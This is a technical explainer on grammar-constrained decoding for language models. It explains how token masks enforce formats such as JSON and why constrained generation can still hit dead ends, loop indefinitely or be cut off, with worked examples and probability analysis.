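# Termination, truncation and dead-end states in grammar-constrained generation

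## How grammar-constrained decoding works and what it checks

Grammar-constrained decoding is a technique for making a large language model write in an exact format. The model builds its output from tokens, which are strings usually a few characters long, and nothing in that process ensures that the result follows the format's rules. This is a problem when another program has to process the output. In JSON, a common notation for structured data, an object whose field n holds the number 42 is written `{"n":42}`, and a program that receives this text without its closing brace will usually reject all of it. A constrained decoder adds an engine, software that runs alongside the model and, before each token is chosen, rules out every token that would break the format. Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance are such engines.

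Most engines ensure only that the text so far is the beginning of some correct output, not that the model will ever complete it. A constrained model can therefore still return half an object, generate a number that never ends, or reach a point where the engine permits no token.

### From scores to a masked token

At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text generated so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of 128,000 tokens for Llama-3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The decoder then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding).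 It appends the token to the text and runs the model again. Generation stops when the decoder selects a special end token, which adds no text.

The engine steps in between the scores and the draw. It computes a mask, the set of tokens that it allows at this step, and sets the score of every other token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a forbidden token gets probability zero, and softmax spreads the whole probability over the tokens that remain. If $p(v \mid x)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ after text $x$, and $M(x)$ is the mask, the decoder draws from

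$$q(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{w \in M(x)} p(w \mid x)} \quad \text{for } v \in M(x),$$

and $q(v \mid x) = 0$ for every other token. Some decoders reach the same distribution by another route. In the algorithm that Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, present, the decoder draws a token first and checks it afterwards; if the token fails, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws again from the rest.

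Dividing by the sum (renormalising) hides how unlikely the permitted tokens originally were. Suppose a model gives the first token of its answer a probability of 0.97 for `Sure`, 0.02 for `{"` and 0.01 for `{`. If the grammar forbids `Sure`, the two JSON tokens rise to two thirds and one third, which keeps their ratio but loses the information that both were unlikely. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sequence of such tokens can end up with a high constrained probability even though the model originally gave it a low one. In the paper's example, the grammar excludes the model's preferred words, "great" and "huge". Greedy decoding picks "real" from the permitted words and continues to "real disaster", when the correct output was "major success".

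The mask also does not account for how likely the model is to complete a valid string after each token. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives a small example in which the format allows only two strings, `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` with probability 0.6 and `b` with probability 0.4. Both are legal, so the mask changes nothing at the first step. After `a`, the model would stop with probability 0.1, but after `b`, it would write the required `a` with probability only 0.01. If we ran the model without a mask and kept only the valid outputs, about 6% of them would start with `b` (0.004 out of 0.064), compared with 40% under the mask.

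### Describing a format to a machine

To compute a mask, an engine needs the format in a form it can track one character at a time. A regular expression is a compact pattern for simple formats. For example, `\{"n":[1-9][0-9]*\}` describes an opening brace, the key "n" in quotation marks, a colon, a digit from 1 to 9, any number of further digits and a closing brace. The backslashes mark the braces as literal characters. Every regular expression has an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads characters. Some states are accepting, which means that the text matches the pattern if the machine is in one of them when the text ends.

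Finite automata cannot follow nesting of unlimited depth. If the value of n may be another object of the same kind, as in `{"n":{"n":42}}`, the machine has to track how many braces are open, and a fixed number of states can only count up to some limit. Context-free grammars describe such formats with rules that may refer to themselves. Two rules are enough here: a value is either a number or an object, and an object is an opening brace, the key "n", a colon, a value and a closing brace. The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. It pushes a record of where to resume at each opening brace and removes that record at the matching closing brace. The text is complete only when the outermost object has closed and the stack is empty.

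Characters and tokens do not correspond one-to-one, since one token may hold several characters or end in the middle of a number. This causes little trouble for finite automata. The usual automaton is deterministic, meaning that each state has at most one successor for each character. Because a token is a fixed string, reading it from a given state leads to exactly one next state or to a failure, as Asadulaev (2026) observes in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the common pipeline, which converts a JSON schema (a description of the permitted keys and types) into a regular expression, then into an automaton, and finally into a table that stores the allowed tokens for every state.

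Engines differ in how they compute the mask. Asadulaev puts a complete table of next states at 1.5 GB for an automaton with 1,970 states and a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, and instead recomputes the needed row at each step, which takes 7 to 18 microseconds. These differences do not change what an exact mask contains, so a faster exact engine is no more likely to finish its outputs. Alpay and Senturk prove that two grammars which describe the same set of strings allow the same tokens after every prefix, even if the machines built from them differ.

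### One object, token by token

The pattern above gives an automaton with eight states. It starts in state 0 and moves through states 1 to 5 as it reads the fixed text `{"n":` one character at a time, so it is in state 5 just before the first digit. In state 6 it has read at least one digit. The closing brace leads to state 7, the only accepting state.

Take a toy vocabulary of thirteen tokens: the single characters `{`, `"`, `n`, `:`, `4`, `2` and `}`, the longer tokens `{"`, `":`, `42`, `2}` and `Sure`, and the end token. One possible run looks like this:

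| Text so far | State | Mask | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | `{` and `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | 2 | `n` | `n` |
| `{"n` | 3 | `"` and `":` | `":` |
| `{"n":` | 5 | `4`, `2`, `42` and `2}` | `4` |
| `{"n":4` | 6 | `4`, `2`, `42`, `2}` and `}` | `2` |
| `{"n":42` | 6 | `4`, `2`, `42`, `2}` and `}` | `}` |
| `{"n":42}` | 7 | end token | end token |

The first token moves the automaton through state 1 to a later state. After `{"`, the mask allows only one token, so the model's probabilities don't affect the choice. The mask never allows the token `Sure`, because no state has a valid transition on `S`.

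Every text in the left column is a valid prefix, meaning that at least one continuation, possibly empty, turns it into a string of the format. Only the text in the last row is a complete output. If generation stopped in any earlier row, the result would not parse, even though the engine had worked correctly up to that point.

In rows five and six, the second digit takes the automaton from state 6 back to state 6, and the mask stays the same. Judged by the automaton's state, the text is no closer to its end than it was before that digit.

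### The invariant and its proof

Write $L$ for the set of all complete outputs, $V$ for the vocabulary without the end token, and $xvy$ for the text $x$ followed by the token $v$ and some further text $y$. An exact mask follows two rules. An ordinary token is allowed exactly when some continuation completes the text:

$$v \in M(x) \iff \text{there is a } y \text{ such that } xvy \in L.$$

The end token is allowed exactly when $x \in L$.

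These rules imply that any output ending with the end token is in the language. We assume that $L$ contains at least one string.

1. The empty text is a valid prefix, because any string in $L$ continues it.
2. If $x$ is a valid prefix and the decoder appends a token $v$ from $M(x)$, then $xv$ is a valid prefix too. That is the first rule read from left to right. By induction the text is a valid prefix at every step.
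3. If the decoder draws the end token after $x$, the second rule gives $x \in L$. The output is complete.

Alpay and Senturk state this as their soundness proposition, which covers every sample that finishes with the end token. Their proof closes with the remark that "termination implies membership". The converse does not follow, and the proof gives no reason why the end token should ever come. A run that writes `{"n":4` and then keeps adding 4s satisfies the first two steps for as long as it continues.

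The third step alone proves that the output is complete. The first two show that generation does not get stuck. Suppose that $x$ is a valid prefix. If $x$ is complete, the end token is in the mask. Otherwise, some non-empty text completes it, and the first character of that text is an allowed token, provided that the vocabulary contains every character as a token. Mündler and colleagues use this argument to bound the inner loop of their algorithm, which draws and checks candidates for a single position. This loop can reject each token in the vocabulary at most once before it finds an allowed one. The outer loop, which adds one token after another, has no bound and ends only when the end token is chosen.

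*Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that, with an exact engine, any completed string lies in the language, but that this guarantee is "not about termination or semantic correctness of the generated program". "Termination" could mean that decoding stops or that the generated program halts when run. The second reading is more likely, because the paper later lists termination alongside numerical accuracy and the order of calls. On either reading, the guarantee covers only completed strings, so it does not ensure that decoding finishes.

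### Soundness, completeness and termination

Soundness, completeness and termination are separate properties of a constrained decoder. Soundness means that every output ending with the end token is valid. Completeness means that every valid output has a probability above zero. Termination means that generation ends by itself.

Soundness is the easiest of the three to guarantee. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the decoder from its monitor, the component that judges whether a prefix can still be completed. The paper shows that decoding is sound if the check on the finished text is sound, even if the monitor lets through prefixes that have no completion. Its decoder keeps a list of alternative texts and can return to one of them when the current text fails. Many engines keep only a single text, so when their monitor accepts a prefix that has no completion, the run cannot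 produce a finished output. Any outputs they do finish are still valid.

Completeness concerns the opposite error, in which an engine forbids a token it should have allowed. According to Nagy and colleagues, a monitor can avoid both kinds of error for context-free grammars. Beyond context-free grammars, that may be impossible. They note that no checker for well-typed TypeScript programs can be both sound and complete, and their own accepts some prefixes that cannot be extended to a well-typed program. The TypeScript engine by Mündler and colleagues accepts only prefixes that can be, but to do so it excludes some programs with complicated types. Greedy decoding produces only one output per prompt, so it can't be expected to reach every valid string. Nagy and colleagues therefore measure completeness against what the same sampling method could have produced without the constraint.

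*TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) defines the mask so that every allowed token has a valid completion. The definition doesn't require the mask to allow every such token, so an engine that forbids too much still satisfies it. For example, an engine that permits only `{"n":1}` is sound and always stops, but it is useless when the right output is `{"n":42}`. It is therefore easy to get both soundness and termination by giving up enough completeness, but hard to get them while giving up little. Budget-aware masks, which also forbid tokens after which no complete output fits within the token limit, are an attempt to do this.

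Soundness and completeness do not guarantee termination. In the automaton for `{"n":42}`, the mask is exact, so the decoder is sound. If the decoder samples from the full masked distribution and the model gives each token some probability, it can also produce every number that can be spelled with its vocabulary. But the pattern sets no limit on the number's length, so a complete decoder must be able to keep adding digits.

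### How a valid prefix ends invalid

The guarantee that generation never gets stuck depends on an exact mask, which engines do not always compute. Suppose the schema asks for a two-digit number of at least 50, and the engine compares the number with 50 only after the second digit. It lets the model write `{"n":4`, but then no token is allowed, because any second digit gives a number between 40 and 49 and a closing brace would come too early. This is a dead end, a state from which no complete output can be produced, whatever the token limit. An exact mask would have forbidden the 4. Mündler and colleagues guard against dead ends in their automata by removing every state that has no path to an accepting state, so any text that reaches a remaining state can be completed. An automaton in which all reachable states have such a path is called trim.

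Real engines take comparable shortcuts for speed. Li and colleagues report that SynCode checks only the first two grammar symbols in each token and therefore accepts some invalid tokens. Their own method assumes that if the parser has read its input without error and is ready for more, some further input will complete the text. They call this assumption common. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume in their theorem that the engine is exact, and they test this assumption rather than prove it.

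Even with an exact mask, generation can fail in a second way, by looping forever. In state 6, the mask always allows either the closing brace or another digit. If the model generates a digit every time, the text remains a valid prefix, so the engine has no grounds to intervene.

The third failure is the cutoff. Every practical system limits the number of tokens per request, and generation stops at that limit even if the output is incomplete. With a limit of five tokens, the run in the table returns `{"n":42` without its closing brace. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen methods and finds that Outlines, XGrammar, SynCode and several others check whether a prefix can be completed but not whether a completion fits in the remaining tokens. Kato and Tarashima make the same criticism of existing engines and describe the result as "infinite generation or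 truncated outputs". The two can look identical in a log, because the token limit eventually stops a loop as well. Raising the limit by two tokens would let the run in the table finish, whereas a run that keeps choosing digits would only return a longer number.

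## Dead ends: when no allowed token leads to a complete output

Raising the token limit cannot help a run that has reached a dead end, although it can help one whose completions are all too long for the current limit. An exact mask prevents dead ends, so they occur only when the engine's mask differs from the exact one. This can happen because the grammar contains rules that never finish, the engine approximates the mask to save time, or the vocabulary lacks tokens for the required text. It can also happen when a format has rules that no context-free grammar can express.

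The obvious sign of a dead end is an empty mask, as after the 4 in the earlier two-digit example. In some dead ends, however, the engine keeps allowing tokens forever. Such a run looks like one in which the model keeps adding digits to a number that it could end at any step, but a run in a dead end can never reach a complete output.

### Rules that never finish

Suppose a JSON schema describes a chain of records. Each node is an object with one required property, `next`, whose value is another node. With a plain number as an alternative to a node, the grammar is:

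- value → number | node
- node → `{"next":` node `}`

No finite text is a node, since every node needs another one inside it. The schema's author probably meant the last node to hold null. An engine that computes its mask directly from these rules allows an opening brace at the start, because a node begins with one. The model can then only extend `{"next":{"next":{"next":` indefinitely. The mask always allows some token, but never the closing brace. The textbook example is the rule A → a A, which adds an a each time and always leaves another A to expand.

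Symbols like node are called unproductive, and a short procedure finds them:

1. Mark every symbol that has a rule made up only of characters.
2. Mark every symbol that has a rule in which all the symbols already have a mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds no new marks.
4. Delete the unmarked symbols and every rule that mentions one.

In the example, number gets a mark first, and value gets one through number. Node never gets one, because its only rule mentions node. The procedure deletes node and the alternative that leads to it, so the engine now allows only numbers at the start. The grammar still describes the same strings, since the deleted rules never contributed to any. If the start symbol has no mark, the format contains no strings, and the engine can reject the format before generation starts.

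Nagy and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to check whether a set of possible programs is empty. They first treat every part of the set as empty. They then mark a choice as non-empty if any of its options is non-empty, and a construct with several parts as non-empty only if all of its parts are. They give the example of a set E defined as the union of E and E, which contains no programs even though nothing in its definition looks empty.

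Deleting unproductive symbols restores the invariant because a pushdown automaton's stack records what must still be written to complete the text. If every symbol on the stack can produce a finite string, writing those strings in order completes the text. This largely justifies Li and colleagues' assumption that a parser ready for more input can always finish, but the assumption also covers the lexer, which groups characters into units such as numbers, names and brackets before parsing. Suppose a grammar requires two numbers in a row with nothing between them. Both symbols are productive, so the procedure deletes neither. But a lexer that always reads the longest possible number turns `42` into one number, and the parser never receives the second.

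Trimming is simpler for finite automata. The engine searches backwards from the accepting states and deletes every state it does not reach. *SynCode* (2024) gives the example of an automaton for whole numbers, in which one of the three states catches any text that is not a number and cannot be left. The SynCode engine rejects any token that leads to that state. Pushdown automata need the grammar procedure instead, because whether a state can still lead to acceptance also depends on the stack. A cap on the stack's depth can also bring dead ends back.

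Mündler and colleagues prove that every valid prefix leads to some state in any automaton for the format, trim or not. The converse, that every text leading to a state is a valid prefix, requires trimming. They also show that joining two trim automata end to end gives a trim automaton only if the second accepts at least one string. If it accepts none, the first part works normally and the run gets stuck at the join.

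### Masks that allow too much

*SynCode* allows some invalid tokens because it looks up precomputed masks for only the next one or two lexical units. For example, the arithmetic expression `((2` has two open brackets. If the vocabulary contains the token `)))`, an engine that checks only the token's first two units will allow it, because two closing brackets are legal here. The result, `((2)))`, has one closing bracket too many, and no continuation can make it valid.

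*SynCode* calls its algorithm provably sound, meaning that the mask keeps every valid token. Nagy and colleagues call this property completeness, and it does not rule out dead ends. *SynCode* proves that the mask is exact only for a longer lookahead, which is computationally demanding. Its Python grammar has 94 kinds of unit, which allow up to 8,836 sequences of two units and 830,584 of three.

An engine can also err in the opposite direction by forbidding any token it has not fully checked. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, 2024) presents DOMINO, an engine that does this when its lookahead is short. Its finished outputs follow the grammar even with the shortest lookahead, but their content gets worse. On a set of school maths problems with answers in JSON, Mistral 7B solved 41.5% without constraints and 41.8% with unlimited lookahead, but only 30.8% at the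 shortest setting and 10% at the next one up. The paper attributes the loss to forbidding tokens that span several units of the grammar, which forced the model to use unusual spacing.

Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, found a similar restriction in the grammar mode of Outlines at the time. In their example, which uses invented scores, a model scores the call `foo(123)` above `bar(456)`, but the highest-scoring tokenization of `foo(123)` uses a token that crosses a boundary between units. The engine forbids that tokenization, so the output is `bar(456)` instead. A mask that is too strict in this way avoids dead ends as long as it leaves at least one route to a valid output, but it can change the answer.

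A schema can produce a mask that allows too many tokens even if each of its parts is exact. Suppose a schema uses `allOf` to combine two parts, one requiring the property `n` to be a string and the other requiring it to be an integer. An engine that combines these requirements only when it reaches the value lets the model write `{"n":` and then finds no legal token, because a string starts with a quotation mark and an integer does not.

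The engine can also miss a contradiction if it checks each constraint separately. For example, one pattern might require a string of digits ending in 0, and another a string of digits ending in 5. Each pattern has a trim automaton. If the engine runs the two side by side, another digit is always legal, because after any digit each automaton can still reach an accepting state, but the two never reach one at the same time. The engine therefore has to trim the combination of the two automata. According to Koo and colleagues, the JSON texts that fit a schema form a regular language, as long as the schema limits recursion. A finite automaton can then represent the whole schema, and a search through its states finds every such contradiction before generation starts.

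If the contradictory property n is required, no object fits the schema, and the engine should reject the schema. If n is optional, an object without it is still possible, so the engine only has to forbid the key. It has to do so before the key is complete, at the first character that no other permitted key shares.

Nagy and colleagues apply the same principle to a sum of odd integers whose total is even. After `1+2`, their tool allows another digit, because the text can still become `1+221`, but it rejects a plus sign, which would end the second number at 2, an even number. The tool first removes all sums with even terms from the set of possible completions, then removes those with an odd total, and only then checks whether any completions remain.

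### Text that the vocabulary cannot spell

Even a trim automaton with an exact character check can lead to a dead end if the vocabulary has no token for a character the format requires. The toy vocabulary used for `{"n":42}` contains only the digits 4 and 2. This excludes `{"n":7}` but causes no dead end, because other numbers remain. If the format required the number to end in 7, the engine would keep allowing 4s and 2s, but the model could never complete the output because no token contains a 7.

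Banning tokens has the same effect as shrinking the vocabulary. If a user bans the token `}`, the model can still finish with `2}`, but every number then has to end in 2. If the user also bans `2}`, no object can close. The mask still contains digits at every step, so it is never empty and the engine gets no signal of the dead end.

The reliable remedy is to trim the automaton after translating it from characters to tokens. Koo and colleagues translate it with a transducer, an automaton that also produces output, which reads each token and writes out its characters. Combining the transducer with the automaton for the format gives a new automaton whose steps are whole tokens. They prove that it accepts a sequence of tokens exactly when the resulting text matches the format. They also point out that some matching texts have no counterpart in the new automaton because no sequence of tokens spells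 them, such as hexadecimal numbers containing letters when the tokens cover only the digits 0 to 9. With both closing tokens banned, trimming the new automaton would delete all its states, and the engine could report the problem at once.

The other remedy is a vocabulary that includes each of the 256 possible bytes as a token. Computers store text as bytes, so such a vocabulary can spell any text. The earlier argument that generation never gets stuck then works with bytes in place of characters. The first byte of any completion is an allowed token, and so is each byte after it, so the model can generate the whole completion one byte at a time.

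Mündler and colleagues rely on a slightly weaker condition, that the vocabulary contains all common characters. That is enough for ordinary program code, but a schema could require a fixed value containing a rare symbol that has no token of its own. Byte tokens cover this case if the engine tracks bytes rather than characters, since the text can then end in the middle of a character, as it does after the first of the two bytes in é.

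This argument would fail if some of the byte tokens were banned. It would also fail if the model had to split text the same way as its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because that rule would usually forbid spelling a word byte by byte.

### Variables and types

Programming languages have rules that connect distant parts of a program. Suppose a function `close` takes a file as its argument, but the program has no variable that holds a file and no way to obtain one. A context-free grammar allows `close(` followed by any name, but a type checker would reject every possible argument. `close(` is therefore a dead end, and an exact mask would have to forbid the call before the model generates the opening bracket.

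Checking the types of the code written so far is not enough to detect a dead end. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `parseInt` expects a string and `num` is a number. Closing the parenthesis there would cause a type error, but adding `.toString()` first would turn the number into a string. The engine has to determine whether any sequence of operations leads from the type it has to the type it needs. Such sequences can be arbitrarily long, so trying all of them would never finish.

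Nagy and colleagues note that checking whether a prefix has a valid completion is undecidable in general, even when every finished program is easy to check. Suppose, as an artificial example, that each output in a format must contain a computer program followed by a list of every step in its run until it stops. A finished list is easy to verify because each step has to follow from the one before. But a text that contains only the program has a valid completion exactly when that program eventually stops, and deciding this for all programs is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves.

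An engine for such a language therefore has to give something up, and Mündler and colleagues give up some valid programs to keep the invariant. Their engine treats types as points in a network and operations as links between them, and allows a token only if it finds a path from the current type to the required one. It skips highly complex types because the search might otherwise never end. Declared variables are easier because the engine lists the names in scope. If `x` is a number and `xy` is a string, the unfinished name `x` can still become either variable.

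By contrast, the TypeScript checker of Nagy and colleagues does not exclude any valid program. In a function call, it checks the argument types only once the function is fully known. This weakens the invariant during generation, and only the final check ensures that returned programs are valid.

Nagy and colleagues compared the two tools on 72 TypeScript tasks with three models at five sampling temperatures, for 1,080 runs per tool. The code compiled in 932 runs with their own tool, 1,035 with Mündler and colleagues' tool, 781 without constraints, and 651 with a grammar alone. The tools also differ in how much of TypeScript they support, so the results do not show that forbidding dead ends works better than tolerating them. Nagy and colleagues attribute their lower score to their smaller subset of TypeScript, which the models would otherwise often have left at high temperatures. The small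 subset probably also explains why the grammar alone did worse than no constraint.

A third option is to design the language to make the question easy. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, use sLua, a simplified version of the scripting language Lua with explicit types. Their parser is a tree of smaller parsers, each with its own grammar. When it creates a smaller parser, it fills in the variables and functions that the program may use at that point. If the text so far has several possible readings, the tree keeps a branch for each and deletes those that the next piece of text contradicts. Every remaining branch leads to at least one valid program, and the paper claims that the method can still generate every correct sLua program. The drawback is that this approach can't use an existing language unchanged.

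### When no token is left

If the mask is empty, the denominator of the sampling formula is zero, and the decoder has no distribution to draw from. Published algorithms tend not to handle this case. The draw-and-check loop of Mündler and colleagues has nothing left to rescale once it has rejected every token. The algorithm of Li, Rahili and Zhao, as printed, would endlessly try every token, accept none and query the model again with the same text. An implementation therefore needs a rule for empty masks, and that rule determines whether the caller learns that something went wrong.

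Raising an error is the most transparent response because the caller knows the output is lost and can try again or correct the schema. The general algorithm of Nagy and colleagues similarly returns a special failure value when it has no candidate texts left.

Forcing the end token at a dead end is the response that leaves an invalid output unreported. It breaks the proof of soundness because the output is incomplete, and the caller receives an incomplete object with the usual signal that the model has finished. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also force the end token after the last closing brace of a JSON object, which is harmless because the output is complete and no other token is legal there. The signal is the same in both cases, so the caller has to parse the text to tell them apart.

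This check seems worth making, because constrained decoding has returned broken JSON. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues parsed the JSON outputs of two models on two tasks and found that 92.2% to 99.5% were well-formed with llama.cpp and 89.7% to 98.8% with their own engine. These rates don't separate dead ends from cutoffs or other causes. Koo and colleagues report a better result for a fixed schema, where the share of valid outputs rose from 9% to 100% for Gemma-2B and from 65% to 100% for Gemma-7B.

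A decoder can run out of candidates without reaching a dead end. Many decoders keep only the k most likely tokens (top-k sampling), and if the engine applies its mask after that, all k may be illegal. For example, if a model gives `Sure` a probability of 0.97 at the start of a JSON object and k is 1, the mask leaves no candidates, although `{` would have been legal. Koo and colleagues see this risk in PICARD, an earlier system that checks only the most likely tokens. Applying the mask first avoids the problem, so an error here indicates a fault in the sampling rather than the format.

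Backtracking removes the last token, forbids it at that position and samples again. The version that Nagy and colleagues tested goes back one token at a time and stops after 150 seconds. If the run entered the dead end many tokens earlier, the engine may have to try every allowed token at each position on the way back. Backtracking does not return invalid output as long as the decoder also checks the finished text, but it takes time and can fail.

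A smaller correction is to re-split the last token when it crosses a boundary. Li, Rahili and Zhao point out that an earlier method could accept a long token with a valid start and an invalid end. Their algorithm generates a program in segments. If the model draws the token `({` and the current segment ends after `(`, the algorithm removes the token but keeps `(` as fixed text. The next token must then begin with `(` but may continue in any way that the next segment permits. If `{` is illegal there, the model can still choose another token, such as `(` alone. This repairs only errors inside the last token and cannot undo an earlier choice.

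None of these responses applies when a completion exists but the model is unlikely to write it. Nagy and colleagues describe a program in which the model declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it inside a loop. Their type-checking engine forbids the change but does not go back to the declaration, because the program can still end correctly. They report that the model usually fails to recover from such conflicts, and at best continues with legal but useless text, such as whitespace or comments.

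## Why a grammar that permits repetition may never stop

A model may never stop adding digits to the number in `{"n":42}` if the format sets no limit on its length. Unbounded whitespace, strings and arrays allow similar repetition. Whether a run ends depends on how much probability the model gives to the tokens that end the repetition.

### The probability of staying in a loop

Let $e_t$ be the exit probability at step $t$, meaning the probability that the decoder draws a token that leaves the loop, given that it has not left before. The probability that the run is still in the loop after $n$ steps is

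$$S_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - e_t).$$

If the chance of continuing a loop is 0.99 at every step, about 0.7% of runs are still looping after 500 steps ($0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$). If the chance is 0.999, about 61% are. In both cases the share shrinks towards zero as the steps increase, so every run eventually leaves the loop, but a 500-token limit would cut off most runs in the second case before they did.

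A shrinking exit probability can change the outcome completely. Suppose that it is $1/(t+1)^2$, so a quarter at the first step, a ninth at the next and a sixteenth after that. Each factor in the product equals $t(t+2)/(t+1)^2$, most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

$$S_n = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n+2}{n+1}.$$

This product tends to one half, so half of all runs never exit, although each could have exited at any step. If the exit probability shrinks more slowly, as $1/(t+1)$, the product is $1/(n+1)$ and every run eventually exits.

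| Exit probability at step $t$ | Still looping after 500 steps | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 61% | 0% |
| $1/(t+1)$ | 0.2% | 0% |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 50.1% | 50% |

The last row differs from the others in the sum of its exit probabilities. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that, as long as no single exit probability equals one, the product falls to zero exactly when the sum is infinite. The sum of $1/(t+1)^2$ over all steps is about 0.64, so the product stays above zero. They call a model tight if its outputs are finite with probability one. Other authors call this property "consistent".

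Applying this to the end token gives an exact test for tightness, but the test requires averaging the end token's probability over all texts of each length, which usually takes too much computation. Du and colleagues therefore mostly use a simpler condition, which the textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also gives. It requires a lower bound on the end token's probability that depends only on the length of the text. If these bounds, summed over all lengths, add up to infinity, the model is tight.

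Giving the end token nonzero probability at every step is neither sufficient for tightness, as the last row of the table illustrates, nor necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a tight model that ends with probability 0.1 at every other step and never in between. The second point matters for constrained decoding, because a correct mask gives the end token probability zero until the output is complete.

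### How the mask removes the likely exits

Suppose a prompt asks for JSON, but the model would normally begin with a sentence of explanation. It gives 98% of the probability to tokens that start prose, 1.5% to a newline and 0.5% to an opening brace. JSON allows whitespace before an object, so the mask keeps both the newline and the brace. Dividing their probabilities by the remaining 2% gives 75% for the newline and 25% for the brace.

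Without the mask, the model would rarely have produced a newline, and would probably have followed it with prose. The mask rules out prose before and after the newline, so only the brace can end the run of whitespace.

If these probabilities stayed the same, the model would write three newlines on average before the brace, and only about 0.3% of runs would reach twenty. But the probabilities depend on the text so far, which now consists of newlines. Suppose that after a while the model still gives 98% to prose, but the rest has shifted to 1.98% for the newline and 0.02% for the brace. The exit probability is then 1%, as in the first row of the table. At 1.998% and 0.002%, it is 0.1%. In both cases the unmasked model would have at least a 98% chance of ending the run of newlines at the next step, so running it without the mask would not reveal the loop.

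Only the ratio between the two allowed tokens matters. If $g$ is the newline's score minus the brace's score, then

$$e = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(g)}.$$

A score gap of 1.1 gives the newline a 75% probability, a gap of 4.6 gives it 99%, and a gap of 6.9 gives it 99.9%. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the looping worse. The decoder divides all scores by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap. Odds of 99 to 1 become 9,801 to 1, and the share of runs still looping after 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 95%.

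Tuccio and colleagues document a case in which the mask forced a model to generate very unlikely tokens while translating an English sentence into glosses, which are written labels for signs. Greedy decoding chose `THE`, the most likely first token, with a probability of 0.82. The grammar then allowed only glosses that begin with those letters, so the model had to complete `THEREFORE-DESC` from tokens to which it had assigned almost no probability. This happened twice in the output. The run still finished, and the rest of the translation was largely correct. If the format had allowed an unbounded field at that point, the model could have kept adding text to that field instead.

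### Why repeated text becomes more likely

The gap $g$ tends to grow during a loop because, in ordinary text, repetition is good evidence of more repetition. Another blank line is much more likely after thirty blank lines than after one, and a model trained to predict the next token learns this pattern. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, also have attention heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token and raise the probability of whatever came next. In a run of newlines, nearly every earlier newline precedes another newline, so nearly all of these matches make another newline more likely.

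Each repetition raises the probability of the next, and the mask prevents the model from interrupting the pattern with prose. A model can also get stuck repeating itself without a mask. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) shows a small network trained on Wikipedia text writing the title "The One" over and over.

Whether some runs never end depends on how fast the gap grows. Du and colleagues compare two recurrent networks, an older type of language model that carries a summary of the text from step to step. At each step, both networks can only write the letter a or end the run. In one, the gap grows by one at every step, so the end probability is $1/(e^t+1)$, and about 30% of runs continue forever. In the other, the gap grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the end probability is $1/(t+1)$, and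 every run ends. Logarithmic growth is close to the fastest growth that still guarantees this. If the gap is twice the logarithm, the end probability is $1/(t^2+1)$, which has a finite sum over all steps, so some runs again never end.

Transformers can't sustain either kind of growth indefinitely. Du and colleagues prove that the internal values of a transformer with a fixed number of layers stay within a bounded region, however long the text becomes. The scores are therefore bounded too, so the end token's probability never falls below some positive minimum, and the model is tight, meaning it stops with probability 1. But the minimum may be tiny. If the gap between the newline and brace scores levels off at 15, the exit probability is about 0.0000003, and 99.7% of runs are still looping after 10,000 tokens.

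### Greedy decoding and truncated sampling

Greedy decoding can turn a mild preference into a permanent loop. If a newline has a 75% probability and a brace 25%, sampling leaves the loop after three newlines on average, but greedy decoding picks the newline every time. It leaves only if the brace becomes more probable than the newline, and self-reinforcing repetition makes that less likely with every step. If the model reads only a fixed number of recent tokens, the loop is permanent once those tokens are all newlines and the next choice is also a newline, because the input no longer changes.

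Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens carry the same risk. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 and a newline at 99% after masking, the set contains only the newline. Generation then cannot leave the loop while the newline stays above 95%, although 99.3% of runs would have left within 500 steps without nucleus sampling.

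Welleck and colleagues prove the general result for unconstrained text. They build a network that is tight, or consistent in their terms, but always ranks the end token last. Any decoder that drops at least the lowest-ranked token at each step then runs forever with probability one. This covers greedy decoding, top-k sampling, nucleus sampling and beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel. They prove only that such a network exists, so they also measure how often trained models fail to stop.

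In experiments with recurrent networks trained on Wikipedia sentences, outputs counted as non-terminating if they had not ended after 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Sampling from the full distribution always ended. Greedy decoding failed to end in about 12% of cases with a simple network and 1.5% with a stronger one (an LSTM). Nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.2 failed to end in 0.06% and 0.13% of cases, respectively. With GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter transformer further trained on Wikipedia articles, greedy decoding had not ended after 500 tokens in 37.91% of cases, though some of those outputs might have ended later. These small models predate instruction tuning, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the ranking problem does not depend on a model's size.

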